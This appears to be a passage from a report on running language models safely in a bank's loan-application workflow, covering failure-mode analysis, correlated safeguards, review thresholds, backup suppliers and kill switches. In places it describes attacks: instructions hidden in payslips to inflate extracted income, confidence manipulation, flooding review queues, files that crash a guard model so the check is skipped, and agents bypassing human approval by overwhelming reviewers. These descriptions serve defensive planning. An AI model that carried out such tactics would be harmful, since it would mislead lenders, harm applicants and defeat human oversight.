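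Every supplier update calls for a new round of expensive tests. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026), of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, writes that banks struggle to keep up because model releases have accelerated since 2024 and each candidate must pass security and supplier checks before a bank can test it on internal data. Hudson combines 452 public tests into scores for different kinds of banking work, which serve as a first screen but do not replace internal evaluation.

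The difficulty Hudson describes is greatest for a bank that wants to compare hundreds of models across dozens of activities. The lender needs to test only two or three models on one kind of document, and once it has the stored files and scoring programs, another round of tests mostly takes computing time. It should repeat the injection tests as well as the accuracy tests, because a model that reads payslips better may be worse at resisting hostile text.

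A firm needs to repeat its injection tests even if it keeps the same model, because attackers can use newer ones. Against an unchanged Gemini 3.7 Flash, the automated tester broke 30 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts when it used Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 69 when it used Gemini 4 Argon.

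## How is a failure-mode analysis of the workflow done?

The lender can only test and monitor for failures that somebody has thought of. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a systematic way to find them: a team goes through a system one part at a time, lists the ways each part could fail, and works out what would follow. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949, NASA's contractors used versions of it in the Apollo programme, and carmakers adopted it in the 1970s. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes FMEA among the nuclear industry's methods that could help developers of language-model systems.

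*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out six steps. The team lists what each part is supposed to do, how it could fail, what could cause each failure, and what the effects would be locally and for the whole system. It then scores the failures and proposes actions.

The lender's extraction step is supposed to report an applicant's monthly income. It can fail by reporting too much, too little, nothing at all, or a different figure each time it runs on the same application. Each failure can have several causes. For example, the reported income may be too high because of a prompt injection or because the model mistook a bonus for regular pay. The team gives each cause its own row in the analysis because these causes need different responses.

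### The lender's worksheet

The table shows eight rows from such an analysis, including one for a guard model in case the lender adds one.

| Step | Failure | Cause | Effect | How the lender would notice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Income too high | An applicant hides an instruction in a payslip | The engine approves a loan it should decline | The income differs from the payroll record | Refer the case to staff |
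| Extraction | Income too low | A payroll company moves the pay period to another page | The engine declines good applicants | Mismatches jump for one payroll company | Send that company's payslips to staff |
| Extraction | Fields change for the same documents | The supplier updates the model without notice | Similar applicants get different decisions | The daily rerun of stored files gives new answers | Return to the old version or suspend the model |
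| Extraction, summary and letter | No output | Supplier outage | Applications wait while the 30-day limit runs | Requests fail | Switch to the fallback |
| Screening | Guard model blocks honest applicants | Ordinary text resembles an instruction | Delays or wrongful refusals | Staff find no attack in most flagged files | Refer flagged files instead of declining them |
| Case summary | An important fact is missing | The model selects the wrong details | Staff decide on an incomplete account | A second reviewer reads the originals for a sample of cases | Use a template with required fields |
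| Letter | Reasons differ from the engine's | The model writes a plausible reason of its own | The lender breaks its duty to give the actual reasons | Code compares the letter with the engine's record | Send a standard letter |
| Income check | Cases pass without a comparison | The payroll feed stops and the code treats a missing record as a match | False incomes go through | The number of completed comparisons drops | Hold the cases until the feed returns |

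The last row is included because safeguards can fail too. A check that lets cases through when it stops working is worse than no check, because people assume it is still running.

An unannounced change of model can be hard to spot. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested Claude Opus 5 for a series of tests, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only trace was a field in each reply that named the model. The lender should store that field with every application and raise an alarm when it changes. This takes almost no effort, but it relies on the supplier labelling the model correctly.

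### A letter with the wrong reasons

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) also provides direct evidence for the row on letters. Pratama and Tseng built a conventional scoring model from a public set of 32,581 loan applications. They used two standard methods to estimate how much each input had raised or lowered an applicant's predicted risk. They then gave the four largest influences, with their directions, to a small language model and asked it to explain the score in plain English.

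In one case audited in detail, a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The scoring model put the chance of default at 94%, mainly because the loan was so large. The language model's explanation attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and choice of a venture loan. Age, income and the venture had lowered the predicted risk, so the explanation got the direction of three of its four factors wrong. It also omitted the size of the loan and included age, which was not among the four influences in the prompt. In a US refusal letter, giving age as a reason could also look like an admission of unlawful discrimination.

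Pratama and Tseng stress that one case cannot establish a failure rate. They used Phi-2, a 2023 language model with only 2.7 billion parameters, so current models may do far better. But the case does show that a carefully restricted prompt doesn't guarantee correct reasons.

They propose three automatic checks. Every factor in the explanation must come from the list in the prompt, each must have the right direction, and the most important factor on the list must appear. If any check fails, the software sends a standard template instead. These checks would have stopped the faulty explanation. The lender could also have code insert the engine's reasons into the letter, so that the model writes only the text around them.

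A letter that passes these checks may still be misleading if the engine uses a statistical score. The two methods of estimating influence agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but ranked them differently. The scoring model also relied heavily on a loan grade that reflected past defaults, so an explanation could omit those defaults even though they had affected the outcome. An engine that applies only fixed rules avoids this problem because it records exactly which limit the applicant exceeded.

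### Which failures to fix first

Teams usually rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. The product, called the risk priority number, is meant to show which failures need attention first. The invented ratings below show how this ranking can go wrong.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
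| The guard model sends honest applicants to staff | 3 | 9 | 5 | 135 |
| An update makes the model understate income on Spanish-language payslips for months | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |

Multiplying the ratings ranks the guard model's needless reviews above the catastrophic faulty update. But the ratings only put failures in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5 but need not be twice as bad, so the product of such ratings has no clear meaning. Comparing average yearly costs reverses the ranking. If the guard model causes ten needless reviews a day at $40 each, they cost $100,000 over 250 working days. If the faulty update would cost $20 million in compensation and fines and happens once in 20 years, it costs an average of $1 million a year.

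Practitioners know about this problem. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, a 2026 analysis of quality checks in radiotherapy, acknowledges that its frequency and detection scales are highly non-linear, but multiplies the scores for consistency and convenience.

The usual reply is to rank failures by severity first and use frequency and detection only to order failures of similar severity. The American and German car industries moved in this direction in 2019, when their joint handbook replaced the product of the three scores with a table of priorities. Ranking by severity puts the faulty update at the top of the lender's list, but it can also lead a team to spend too much on disasters that will almost certainly never happen.

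Where the lender has data on frequency and cost, it can weight failures by their cost, as it does with test errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly defines risk as roughly the probability of a violation times its average severity. But the lender has no reliable frequency for a failure it has never experienced, so a sensible default is to rank the worst failures by severity and the common ones by expected cost.

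A severity ranking is reliable only if the ratings behind it are accurate. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used a severity ranking to sort warnings from an AI system that processed synthetic audit files. The system had a known defect that made it read every document as an invoice, which produced about 46 warnings in each run. The researchers had planted one error in each of 100 sets of documents, but the pattern of warnings was the same with and without the errors.

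The 46 warnings were ranked as marginal, so the sorting rules sent them to automatic tracking without human review. Of the 10,453 warnings, 243 went to people, and 220 of those came from a quirk of the simulator. The sorting cut the number of warnings for people to review by a factor of 43, which Boston and colleagues present as a success, but it also kept reviewers from seeing the warnings about the defect that made the system useless. Each of those warnings was minor, but they shared a severe cause. The lender should rate "the model misreads every payslip from one company" by its effect on all the affected applicants, not by the effect of one wrong field.

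### Why safeguards do not simply multiply

Many failures have more than one safeguard, but the safeguards' miss rates can be multiplied only if their misses are independent. Suppose the lender has two checks for false incomes, and each misses 5% of them. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of false incomes.

Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a common cause that defeats both at once. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a standard formula from reliability engineering, the beta-factor model, to this problem. The common cause affects a fifth of 5%, or 1%, of false incomes. For the other 99%, each check misses with probability *q*, where

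0.01 + 0.99*q* = 0.05,

so *q* is about 4.04%. The share that both checks miss is

0.01 + 0.99*q*² ≈ 1.2%.

If 1,000 false incomes a year reach these checks, about 12 get through instead of two or three.

Nearly all of the 1.2% comes from the common cause, so more checks of the same kind would barely help. A third such check would lower the figure to just over 1.0%, and adding more could never bring it below 1%. A check that shares no cause with the other two would lower it to about 0.23%, even if it missed 20% of false incomes on its own.

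The lender's workflow has several possible common causes.

| Shared cause | What can fail together | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | Extraction and a second request asking the model to check its work | Compare the income with a payroll record in ordinary code |
| The same document | The extracted fields and the summary that staff read | Show staff the original page and the payroll record |
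| The same supplier | The main model, the guard model and a backup model | Use a backup that does not depend on that supplier |

Yang measured how often pairs of safeguards miss the same actions, using 560 actions by AI agents that should have been blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. When Yang paired one of the models with a set of 174 fixed rules, both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. The rules alone were no more accurate than the second language model, but they failed on different cases.

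Yang's test included no adaptive attacks, so its result does not make rules a general solution. The rules missed 52.9% of cases from a field they did not target. The results also depend on whether a case sent to a person counts as caught, and changing this reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The lender should count such a case as caught only if staff have time to review it properly.

Buying the second model from another supplier may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.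 A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

These were multiple-choice questions, where an attractive wrong option can draw several models to the same mistake. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) reports a better result for data extraction, in an experiment where three model runs extracted hazard codes for chemical substances and then voted. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which a single run failed. With only seven substances, though, the models could easily have failed on different ones by chance. The one remaining error followed a supplier fault that removed one of the three votes. The outage had weakened a safeguard against misreading, although a worksheet would list outages and misreadings in separate rows.

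Programs written by different people can also fail on the same inputs. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Because some inputs are inherently hard, two unrelated models and a clerk may all misread the same blurred payslip.

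The lender can avoid assuming that the two checks fail independently by running the same attacked files through both and counting how many get past both. By the rule for clean test results, it would need about 1,200 independent files, with none getting past both checks, to show that the rate at which both fail is below 0.25%. For longer chains of agents, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a statistical lower limit on reliability that does not assume independence.

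### Hazard analysis by control loops

FMEA considers one failure at a time, but harm can occur when no single part seems to have failed. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is better suited to such cases. As *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains, the team starts with the losses it wants to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. It then lists the control actions that could be unsafe and works out how each could happen.

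One control action at the lender is a manager's decision to suspend the language model. An analyst using STPA considers four ways this decision could be unsafe.

| Problem with the action | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The model misreads one company's payslips while average accuracy looks normal |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | A false alarm stops the model, and 800 applications a day go undecided |
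| It comes at the wrong time | The manager suspends the model after the refusal letters have gone out |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The manager restores the model before the supplier has fixed the fault |

The team then asks why a manager would act this way. Perhaps the alarm goes to engineers who have no authority to suspend the model, while the manager sees only a monthly average. An FMEA of the extraction step would probably miss this, because the alarm works and the manager follows the lender's procedure.

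Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The hazards it found include an unlogged model request, two outputs from different model versions with no warning of the difference, and a report released with unresolved errors. All three could happen at the lender, and each would make it harder to reconstruct a decision for an applicant who complains.

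STPA takes a lot of work, even for small systems, so a reasonable compromise is for the lender to use FMEA for the five stages of the workflow and STPA for the few decisions about who may stop, restore or override the model.

### Lists of known agent failures

A team can also compare its worksheet with a published list. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 failure modes that Microsoft's security testers identified through an FMEA of existing and expected AI agents. It separates security failures, such as an attacker taking control of an agent, from safety failures, such as worse service for one group of users. It also separates failures that occur only in agents from older ones that agents make more serious.

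Most entries concern agents that remember past sessions, use tools or work with other agents, so they don't apply to the lender's fixed sequence of steps. A few do apply, such as "loss of data provenance", which should prompt the team to check whether the database records which document an income came from. The list omits misread payslip layouts because it covers existing weaknesses of language models only where agents add something new. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) fills part of that gap with 15 failure modes of language-model applications, including changes between model versions.

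After a year of testing, Microsoft added seven categories to its 2025 list of failure modes. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the failure testers exploited most consistently was bypassing human approval, for example by sending people so many requests that they stopped reading them. The 2025 list already included this failure, but only the testing showed how common it was. An FMEA's first estimates of frequency are guesses, and the lender should revise them after every round of tests and every incident. Microsoft advises using the list to question a design, not as a compliance checklist.

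### Whether the analysis reduces incidents

No published study appears to show that FMEA or STPA reduces incidents in language-model systems. Mylius assessed whether STPA finds more causes, and Boston and colleagues measured how many warnings people would have to review. Pan and colleagues recommend FMEA because of its record in other kinds of engineering, but the evidence from those fields is mixed. In health care evaluations, FMEA had limited validity when used alone.

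Such a study would be difficult because serious incidents are rare, and because firms that analyse their systems carefully probably also test and monitor them better. A firm that starts looking for failures may also record more of them at first. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per 1,000 applications before and after the analysis, with the same effort made to detect them in both periods.

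The lender can run a more modest test of its own worksheet by checking, after each incident, whether the worksheet had a row for the failure, whether the listed signal appeared, and whether the response worked. If most incidents have no row, the team is missing whole kinds of failure. If they have rows but the signals never appeared, the lender needs better monitoring more than it needs additional rows.

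## What should take over when the model cannot be trusted?

The lender has to prepare every response in its worksheet in advance, from referring one file to suspending the model. A manager whose only option is an off switch will reasonably hesitate to use it, because 800 applications a day would then go undecided. Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warns in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* that if a model is in the middle of payments, fraud screening or debt collection, "yanking it offline without a fallback is its own operational incident". Meghji recommends limiting the model's speed first, then limiting its powers, then requiring human approval, and finally stopping it.

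### Six responses

The table adapts this idea to the lender, from the mildest response to the most drastic.

| Response | Trigger | Who may order it | Cost | Failure it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer single cases | The payslip and payroll record lead to different outcomes, or the chance of error is too high | Software, automatically | About $40 a case and some delay | An odd or hostile document |
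| Slow the volume | Mismatches rise and nobody knows why | Any duty manager | Later decisions | A suspected fault |
| Remove permissions | A component tries something outside its task, or letters give wrong reasons | Any duty manager or security engineer | Staff do that step by hand | Injection that reaches a tool, a faulty letter model |
| Switch to a simpler system or another supplier's model | Requests keep failing for two hours, or the daily rerun of stored files goes wrong | Head of operations | Less accurate reading, and the upkeep of a tested backup | Outage, withdrawal, bad update |
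| Send everything to staff | The lender trusts no automatic source of income | Head of lending | 800 undecided applications a day | A wave of hostile documents, for a few days |
| Stop | Decisions or payments do harm that the lender cannot reverse | Anyone on duty for payments, the head of lending for decisions | No decisions while deadlines run | Payments to wrong accounts, a wrong rule in the engine |

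The lender can go straight to any of these fallbacks. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes how Knight Capital, a trading firm, accidentally reactivated an old test program during a software update in August 2012. The program lost $440 million in 45 minutes, which left no time to try a lower speed first. An agent that can move money therefore needs an immediate stop. The lender's extraction model seldom needs one, because a wrong income figure harms nobody until the lender sends a letter or pays out a loan.

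The lender can also use that gap to slow the workflow. If it lets only 500 applications a day through the model, the queue grows by 500 a day. If it instead holds every automatic decision for 24 hours before sending the letter, about 1,000 applications are waiting at any time and the number does not grow. The delay gives analysts a day to notice a jump in one payroll company's mismatches, and it uses only one of the 30 days that the law allows.

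For slower changes, the response should depend on both how far the applicants have shifted and whether results have got worse. Rahman and Tabassum tested a triggered policy of this kind on credit scores. It ignores small shifts, recalibrates the model after a moderate shift only if predictions have also become inaccurate, and retrains it after a severe one. They estimate that this costs about 73% less than yearly retraining, but the figure depends on their assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. The policy also has to wait for loan outcomes, so it could not help with a payslip layout that changed last week.

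A named person should already have the authority to act when something goes wrong. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that a committee that shares this responsibility tends to stall when speed matters. They also point out that a bank's own manager may have no power over a supplier's system unless the contract grants it. This matters most when the AI is part of an entire loan platform that the bank rents. If the lender's own software sends each document to the model, the lender can stop sending them without asking the supplier.

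Many people should be able to tighten controls, but only a few should be able to relax them. A needless 24-hour hold does little harm, whereas a duty manager under pressure from a growing queue might end a necessary hold too early.

### When to refer a single case

Referring a case is worthwhile when the expected cost of the model's errors exceeds the cost of a review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors. Let *p* be the probability that the model is wrong about this case, *C* the cost of an error, *r* the cost of a review and *q* the probability that the reviewer is wrong. The lender should refer the case if

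*pC* > *r* + *qC*, which is the same as *p* > *r*/*C* + *q*.

If an error costs $4,000, a review costs $40 and reviewers get 2% of cases wrong, the threshold is 40/4,000 + 0.02, or 3%. At that threshold, both routes cost $120 on average. The 2% is a placeholder, since a reviewer's accuracy depends on the cases and working conditions. C. K. Chow derived a similar rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones.

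The threshold depends on which error is likely. It falls to 2.7% if approving a bad loan costs $6,000, the figure used earlier. It rises to 8.7% if declining a good applicant costs $600, so the lender would leave many doubtful refusals unreviewed. The $600 figure excludes the harm to the applicant, so the lender should use a lower threshold for refusals than the formula gives.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer is available. If 300 files a day exceed the 3% threshold and staff can review only 120, they should take the 120 with the highest expected savings. If the last of those has an 8% chance of error, reviewing it saves an expected $4,000 × (0.08 − 0.02), or $240, and costs $40. The lender would gain from hiring another reviewer even at several times the present cost.

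### When the model's confidence is wrong

The rule depends on a reliable *p*. When a well-calibrated model assigns a 1% chance of error to a set of answers, about 1% of them are wrong. Suppose a model assigns a 1% chance of error to its answers on 100 files a day, but 5% of those answers are wrong. The lender's dashboard shows all 100 files as low risk, and the rule leaves them unreviewed at an average cost of $200 each. Reviewing them would have cost $120 each, so skipping review costs the lender an extra $8,000 a day.

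Language models are not reliably calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely on multiple-choice questions before the final stages of training, and much less closely afterwards. Newer models may differ, and performance on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of calibration on payslips, so the lender has to measure calibration on its own files.

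Research on abstention, in which a model declines to answer when it is unsure, suggests that a model's confidence is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where abstention matters most. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a small language model on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question and found that it was overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. When it used its own probabilities to decide when to abstain, it could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. A separate classifier, trained to predict the model's errors with the help of some unfamiliar examples, raised this to 56%. The gain is modest, but those examples came from a different source than the test questions, so some of what the classifier learned carried over to new kinds of question.

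An attacker can also manipulate the model's reported confidence. Text in a payslip that makes the model report $7,000 can make it report that it is certain, too. Or the attacker could fill the review queue with hundreds of blurred but harmless files and hope that tired staff approve the malicious one.

For these reasons the lender should estimate *p* from evidence outside the model, such as the payroll company, the quality of the scan and any conflict with the payroll record. If staff have checked 400 payslips from one company and found 20 errors, the estimate is 5% and all that company's payslips go to review. The lender has no estimate for a company it has never seen. By the earlier rule for clean test results, staff would have to check about 100 of that company's payslips without finding an error before 3% became a plausible upper limit for *p*.

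### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, turns a single answer into a range that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It does not rely on the model's stated confidence.

Suppose the lender has 999 stored applications with confirmed incomes. For each one, it calculates the gap between the true and extracted incomes as a share of the extracted income, then sorts the gaps from smallest to largest. With *n* stored cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the method takes the gap at position

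⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a miss rate of 1%, this is the 990th gap. (A 5% miss rate would be useless here. The model reads well over 95% of payslips correctly, so the range would have no width.)

If the 990th gap is 6%, an extracted income of $4,800 becomes a range from $4,512 to $5,088. A case goes to staff for review only if this uncertainty could change the outcome. An applicant with debts of $1,250 has a debt ratio between 24.6% and 27.7%, and the engine approves at either end. With debts of $1,700, the ratio is between 33.4% and 37.7%, which crosses the 36% limit, so the case goes to staff.

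The guarantee holds for any model, even one that estimates its own accuracy badly, but it applies only on average across all applicants. A miss rate of 1% allows about 10 misses a day, and all of them could come from the one payroll company that prints the pay period on a second page. The lender could calculate a separate range for each company, but at this miss rate it would need at least 99 confirmed payslips from each.

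The guarantee also requires the new case to be exchangeable with the stored ones, meaning that it could equally well have been one of them. A new layout breaks this condition, and so does an attacker's file designed to be unlike the honest 999. When the mix of cases changes, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by giving more weight to the stored cases that resemble the new ones. The method requires the lender to know or estimate how the mix has changed, and it does not cover a change in how the document relates to the income.

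Conformal prediction is therefore useful on ordinary days for choosing which unclear payslips get one of the 120 spare reviews. It gives no protection during an attack or just after a payroll company redesigns its payslips, which is when the lender needs the larger responses.

### Another supplier's model

A queue is enough to handle a short outage. On 23 November 2026, requests to Anthropic's models failed at an unusual rate for 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). An outage of that length in the middle of an eight-hour working day would delay about 160 of the lender's applications by about an hour. The errors affected Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models at once, so switching to another model from the same supplier might not have helped. The tracker's worst rating was that some users reported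 problems, so some requests probably still succeeded.

A backup model from a second supplier can fail at the same time as the first. On 3 September 2026, outages at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, overlapped. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, describes outages as common but says it is unusual for all three services to fail together. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) attributes the outages to an infrastructure problem at Anthropic, a routing error at OpenAI, and an outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis that also affected other companies renting capacity there. Public information did not establish whether the three outages shared a cause. The OpenAI faults in the report affected ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, so a lender's backup might have kept working that morning if it ran on OpenAI's service for software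 developers.

Surveys of bankers differ on which dependency is the most dangerous, possibly because they ask different questions. In KPMG's *2026 Banking Technology Survey* (2026), 69% named cloud providers as their biggest concern about concentration. When Wolters Kluwer asked which structural dependency posed the highest systemic risk to AI operations, 37% chose external data, 21% reliance on similar models, 21% the lack of an exit strategy, and only 20% cloud concentration. The lender's payroll feed is external data, and a second language model would not replace it.

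Outages end within hours, but a supplier can withdraw a model for weeks. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US government order. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, reports that the government cited a jailbreaking risk, which Anthropic called minimal. The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026) attributes the order to national security, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) describes the order as an export control directive that led Anthropic to disable "some access". Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but that does not protect against an order like this.

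Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 around 1 July. Crosman (2026) reports in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* that the company added its own fallback, which passes requests that trigger its security controls to the older Opus 4.8. A customer could therefore request one model and receive an answer from another. If a hostile payslip triggered those controls, Opus 4.8 would read it, and that model did much worse than its successor in Anthropic's own injection tests.

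Access to a backup model can also depend on where staff work, and a team without a licence to use the model cannot fall back on it. *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the bank removed Claude from the approved tools there because of licensing terms. *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs had made a similar move in April.

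The lender needs to prepare a backup model before the first one fails. Hudson lists what a bank must complete before it can test a new model on internal data: supplier and security checks, agreements on data handling, and access controls. Many models are available only from companies the bank has no contract with. The lender should finish this work for one backup, run stored payslips through that backup every month, and keep separate prompts if the two models need them.

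A second model gives little protection against prompt injection, because many attacks that work on one model also work on others. Switching models in response to an attack could make things worse if the backup is less resistant. The lender should find out which of its models is more resistant before an attack happens.

### A simpler system without a language model

For most applicants, the lender already has the data to decide without the model. In the earlier example, 90% of applicants had a payroll record or a bank feed, and a credit report lists their debts. During an outage, ordinary code can pass these figures straight to the decision engine, and the lender can give the engine's reasons in a standard letter.

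If the engine refers its usual 8% of those 900 applications, staff receive 72 cases. The other 100 applicants, who have neither source, also go to staff, bringing the total to 172, within the 200 that staff can handle. Without case summaries, though, staff would have to read the original documents. If that cut their capacity by a quarter, to 150, the queue would grow by 22 a day, which the lender could tolerate for weeks.

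This simple system is a much better fallback than sending everything to staff, and hostile text in a payslip cannot affect it. The language model is still useful in normal operation because the simple system does not compare two sources, a check that catches faked payroll records as well as faked payslips. The simple system also has to estimate gross pay for applicants who have only a bank feed, and it ignores anything unusual in the documents. A sensible limit is to approve only smaller loans automatically while it is running and hold the larger ones.

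The simple system still depends on the payroll feed. If that fails along with the model, the lender is back to manual work.

### What staff can absorb

When staff process every application manually, the queue grows by 800 a day. Once the model returns, they can spare only 120 reviews a day for the backlog. The table shows how long the backlog takes to clear by hand.

| Working days without the model | Applications waiting | Working days to clear them by hand |
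|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 7 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 20 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 33 |
| 12 | 9,600 | 80 |

The notice period of 30 calendar days contains about 21 working days, so staff can clear the backlog in time only if the interruption lasts no more than about three days. After a five-day interruption, the last applicants would wait nearly seven weeks. The final row shows an interruption lasting all the weekdays between Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and its return, for a lender with no other fallback.

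The lender can avoid most of this by putting the waiting applications through the restored model. Of the 4,000 waiting after five days, the engine would refer about 320 to staff, who could review them in under three days. This works after an outage, when the waiting files are ordinary ones that the model can read. But if the lender suspended the model because of a wave of hostile documents, the backlog contains those documents, so each file needs an income figure from an independent source before it goes to the engine.

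Sending everything to staff therefore works for only two or three days. The lender should decide in advance what to do after that, because managers will by then be under pressure to restore a model they still do not trust.

### Failing open or closed

When a check stops working, software can fail closed and stop the action, or fail open and let it proceed. The right choice depends on how quickly the action has to happen and whether the firm can undo it.

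| Workflow | Harm from failing open | Harm from failing closed | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Money leaves and may not come back | Wages and rent arrive late | Closed for new payees and large sums, open for small sums to known payees |
| Fraud screening of card payments | Fraud goes through | Honest customers cannot pay | Open up to a limit, with simple rules in place of the model |
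| Lending | Bad loans | Applicants wait | Closed, but for a limited time |

Suppose fraud screening fails for an hour in which 10,000 card payments arrive, averaging $80, and 0.1% of them are fraudulent. Letting them all through costs about $800. Refusing them all turns away 9,990 honest customers, which costs nearly $10,000 even if the bank loses only $1 per refusal. Failing open is cheaper unless fraud exceeds about 1.2% of payments. Fraud could well pass that rate once criminals notice that screening is down, so the limit on the amount matters. Sanctions screening is different because the law forbids payments to sanctioned parties outright, so a bank should hold unscreened payments whatever the delay costs.

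In lending, failing closed should mean holding the application rather than declining it. A broken check is no reason to think that the applicant cannot repay, and a refusal letter would have to give a true reason. The harm from holding an application is small on the first day but grows large by the thirtieth.

A firm should also treat the failure of a whole service differently from a failure on one document. If the guard model crashes on a single file and the software then skips the check, an attacker can bypass the check by submitting a file that crashes the model. Such a file should always go to staff. Skipping the check (failing open) makes sense, if at all, only when the service is down for everyone and no single applicant has caused the outage.

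### The claim that 72% of banks lack kill switches

In April 2026, a Wolters Kluwer survey asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. About 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. These add up to the widely repeated 72% in American Banker's headline, which misreports the total as the share of banks that lack kill switches and failure reporting.

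Each respondent had to choose one of four areas, so someone at a bank with excellent kill switches might still have picked them as the weakest of four strong areas. If people had answered at random, any two areas would together have drawn about 50%. The survey also counted people, not banks. Wolters Kluwer's own press release (2026) adds to the confusion by describing the 34% of respondents as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", which the question never asked.

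The answers show that bankers worry more about stopping and reporting a failure than about compensating customers or preparing for attacks. The number of banks that could actually stop a model is unknown.

A bank may also have a kill switch that nobody would dare to use. Duffus and May, of Wolters Kluwer, argue that if shutting down the model would also stop critical work, "the kill switch exists only on paper". By that standard, the lender has a working kill switch only if it has the simple system described above.

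### Half-finished transactions and earlier decisions

When the lender suspends the model, some applications will usually be unfinished. They may have an extracted income but no decision, a decision but no letter, or an approved loan that the lender has not yet paid out. The software should record each completed stage so that staff can list the applications in each state.

If an application has no decision yet, the software discards the doubtful fields and starts again from the documents. The lender should hold any unsent letters until it has rechecked the income on which those decisions relied. An approval that the applicant has already received may be a binding offer, so the lender should recheck it at once and take legal advice before trying to withdraw it.

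Payments need more care. Suppose the payment program sends $10,000 and the system stops before the confirmation arrives. If the program resends the instruction after the restart, it may pay twice, and if it does not, the applicant may get nothing. The standard solution is to give every payment a unique reference and use the same reference when resending the instruction. The receiving system recognises the reference and makes the payment only once.

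The lender must then recheck the decisions it made between the last time the system was shown to work and the time someone noticed the fault. A fault that a rerun of stored files can detect affects about 1,000 decisions if the rerun is daily and could affect 5,000 if it is weekly.

Suppose the payroll feed fails for ten working days and the code treats every missing record as a match. When the feed returns, code can repeat the comparisons for all 10,000 decisions in minutes, while rechecking them by hand would take staff 83 days of their spare time. If the two incomes lead to different outcomes in 4% of cases, staff have 400 files to examine. They should start with approved loans that the lender has not yet paid out, because it can still prevent those losses. They should then review the refusals, since those applicants may be borrowing elsewhere on worse terms, and leave loans already paid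 out until last. The lender should send a correction and an offer to reconsider to anyone it wrongly declined.

### Rehearsals and switching back

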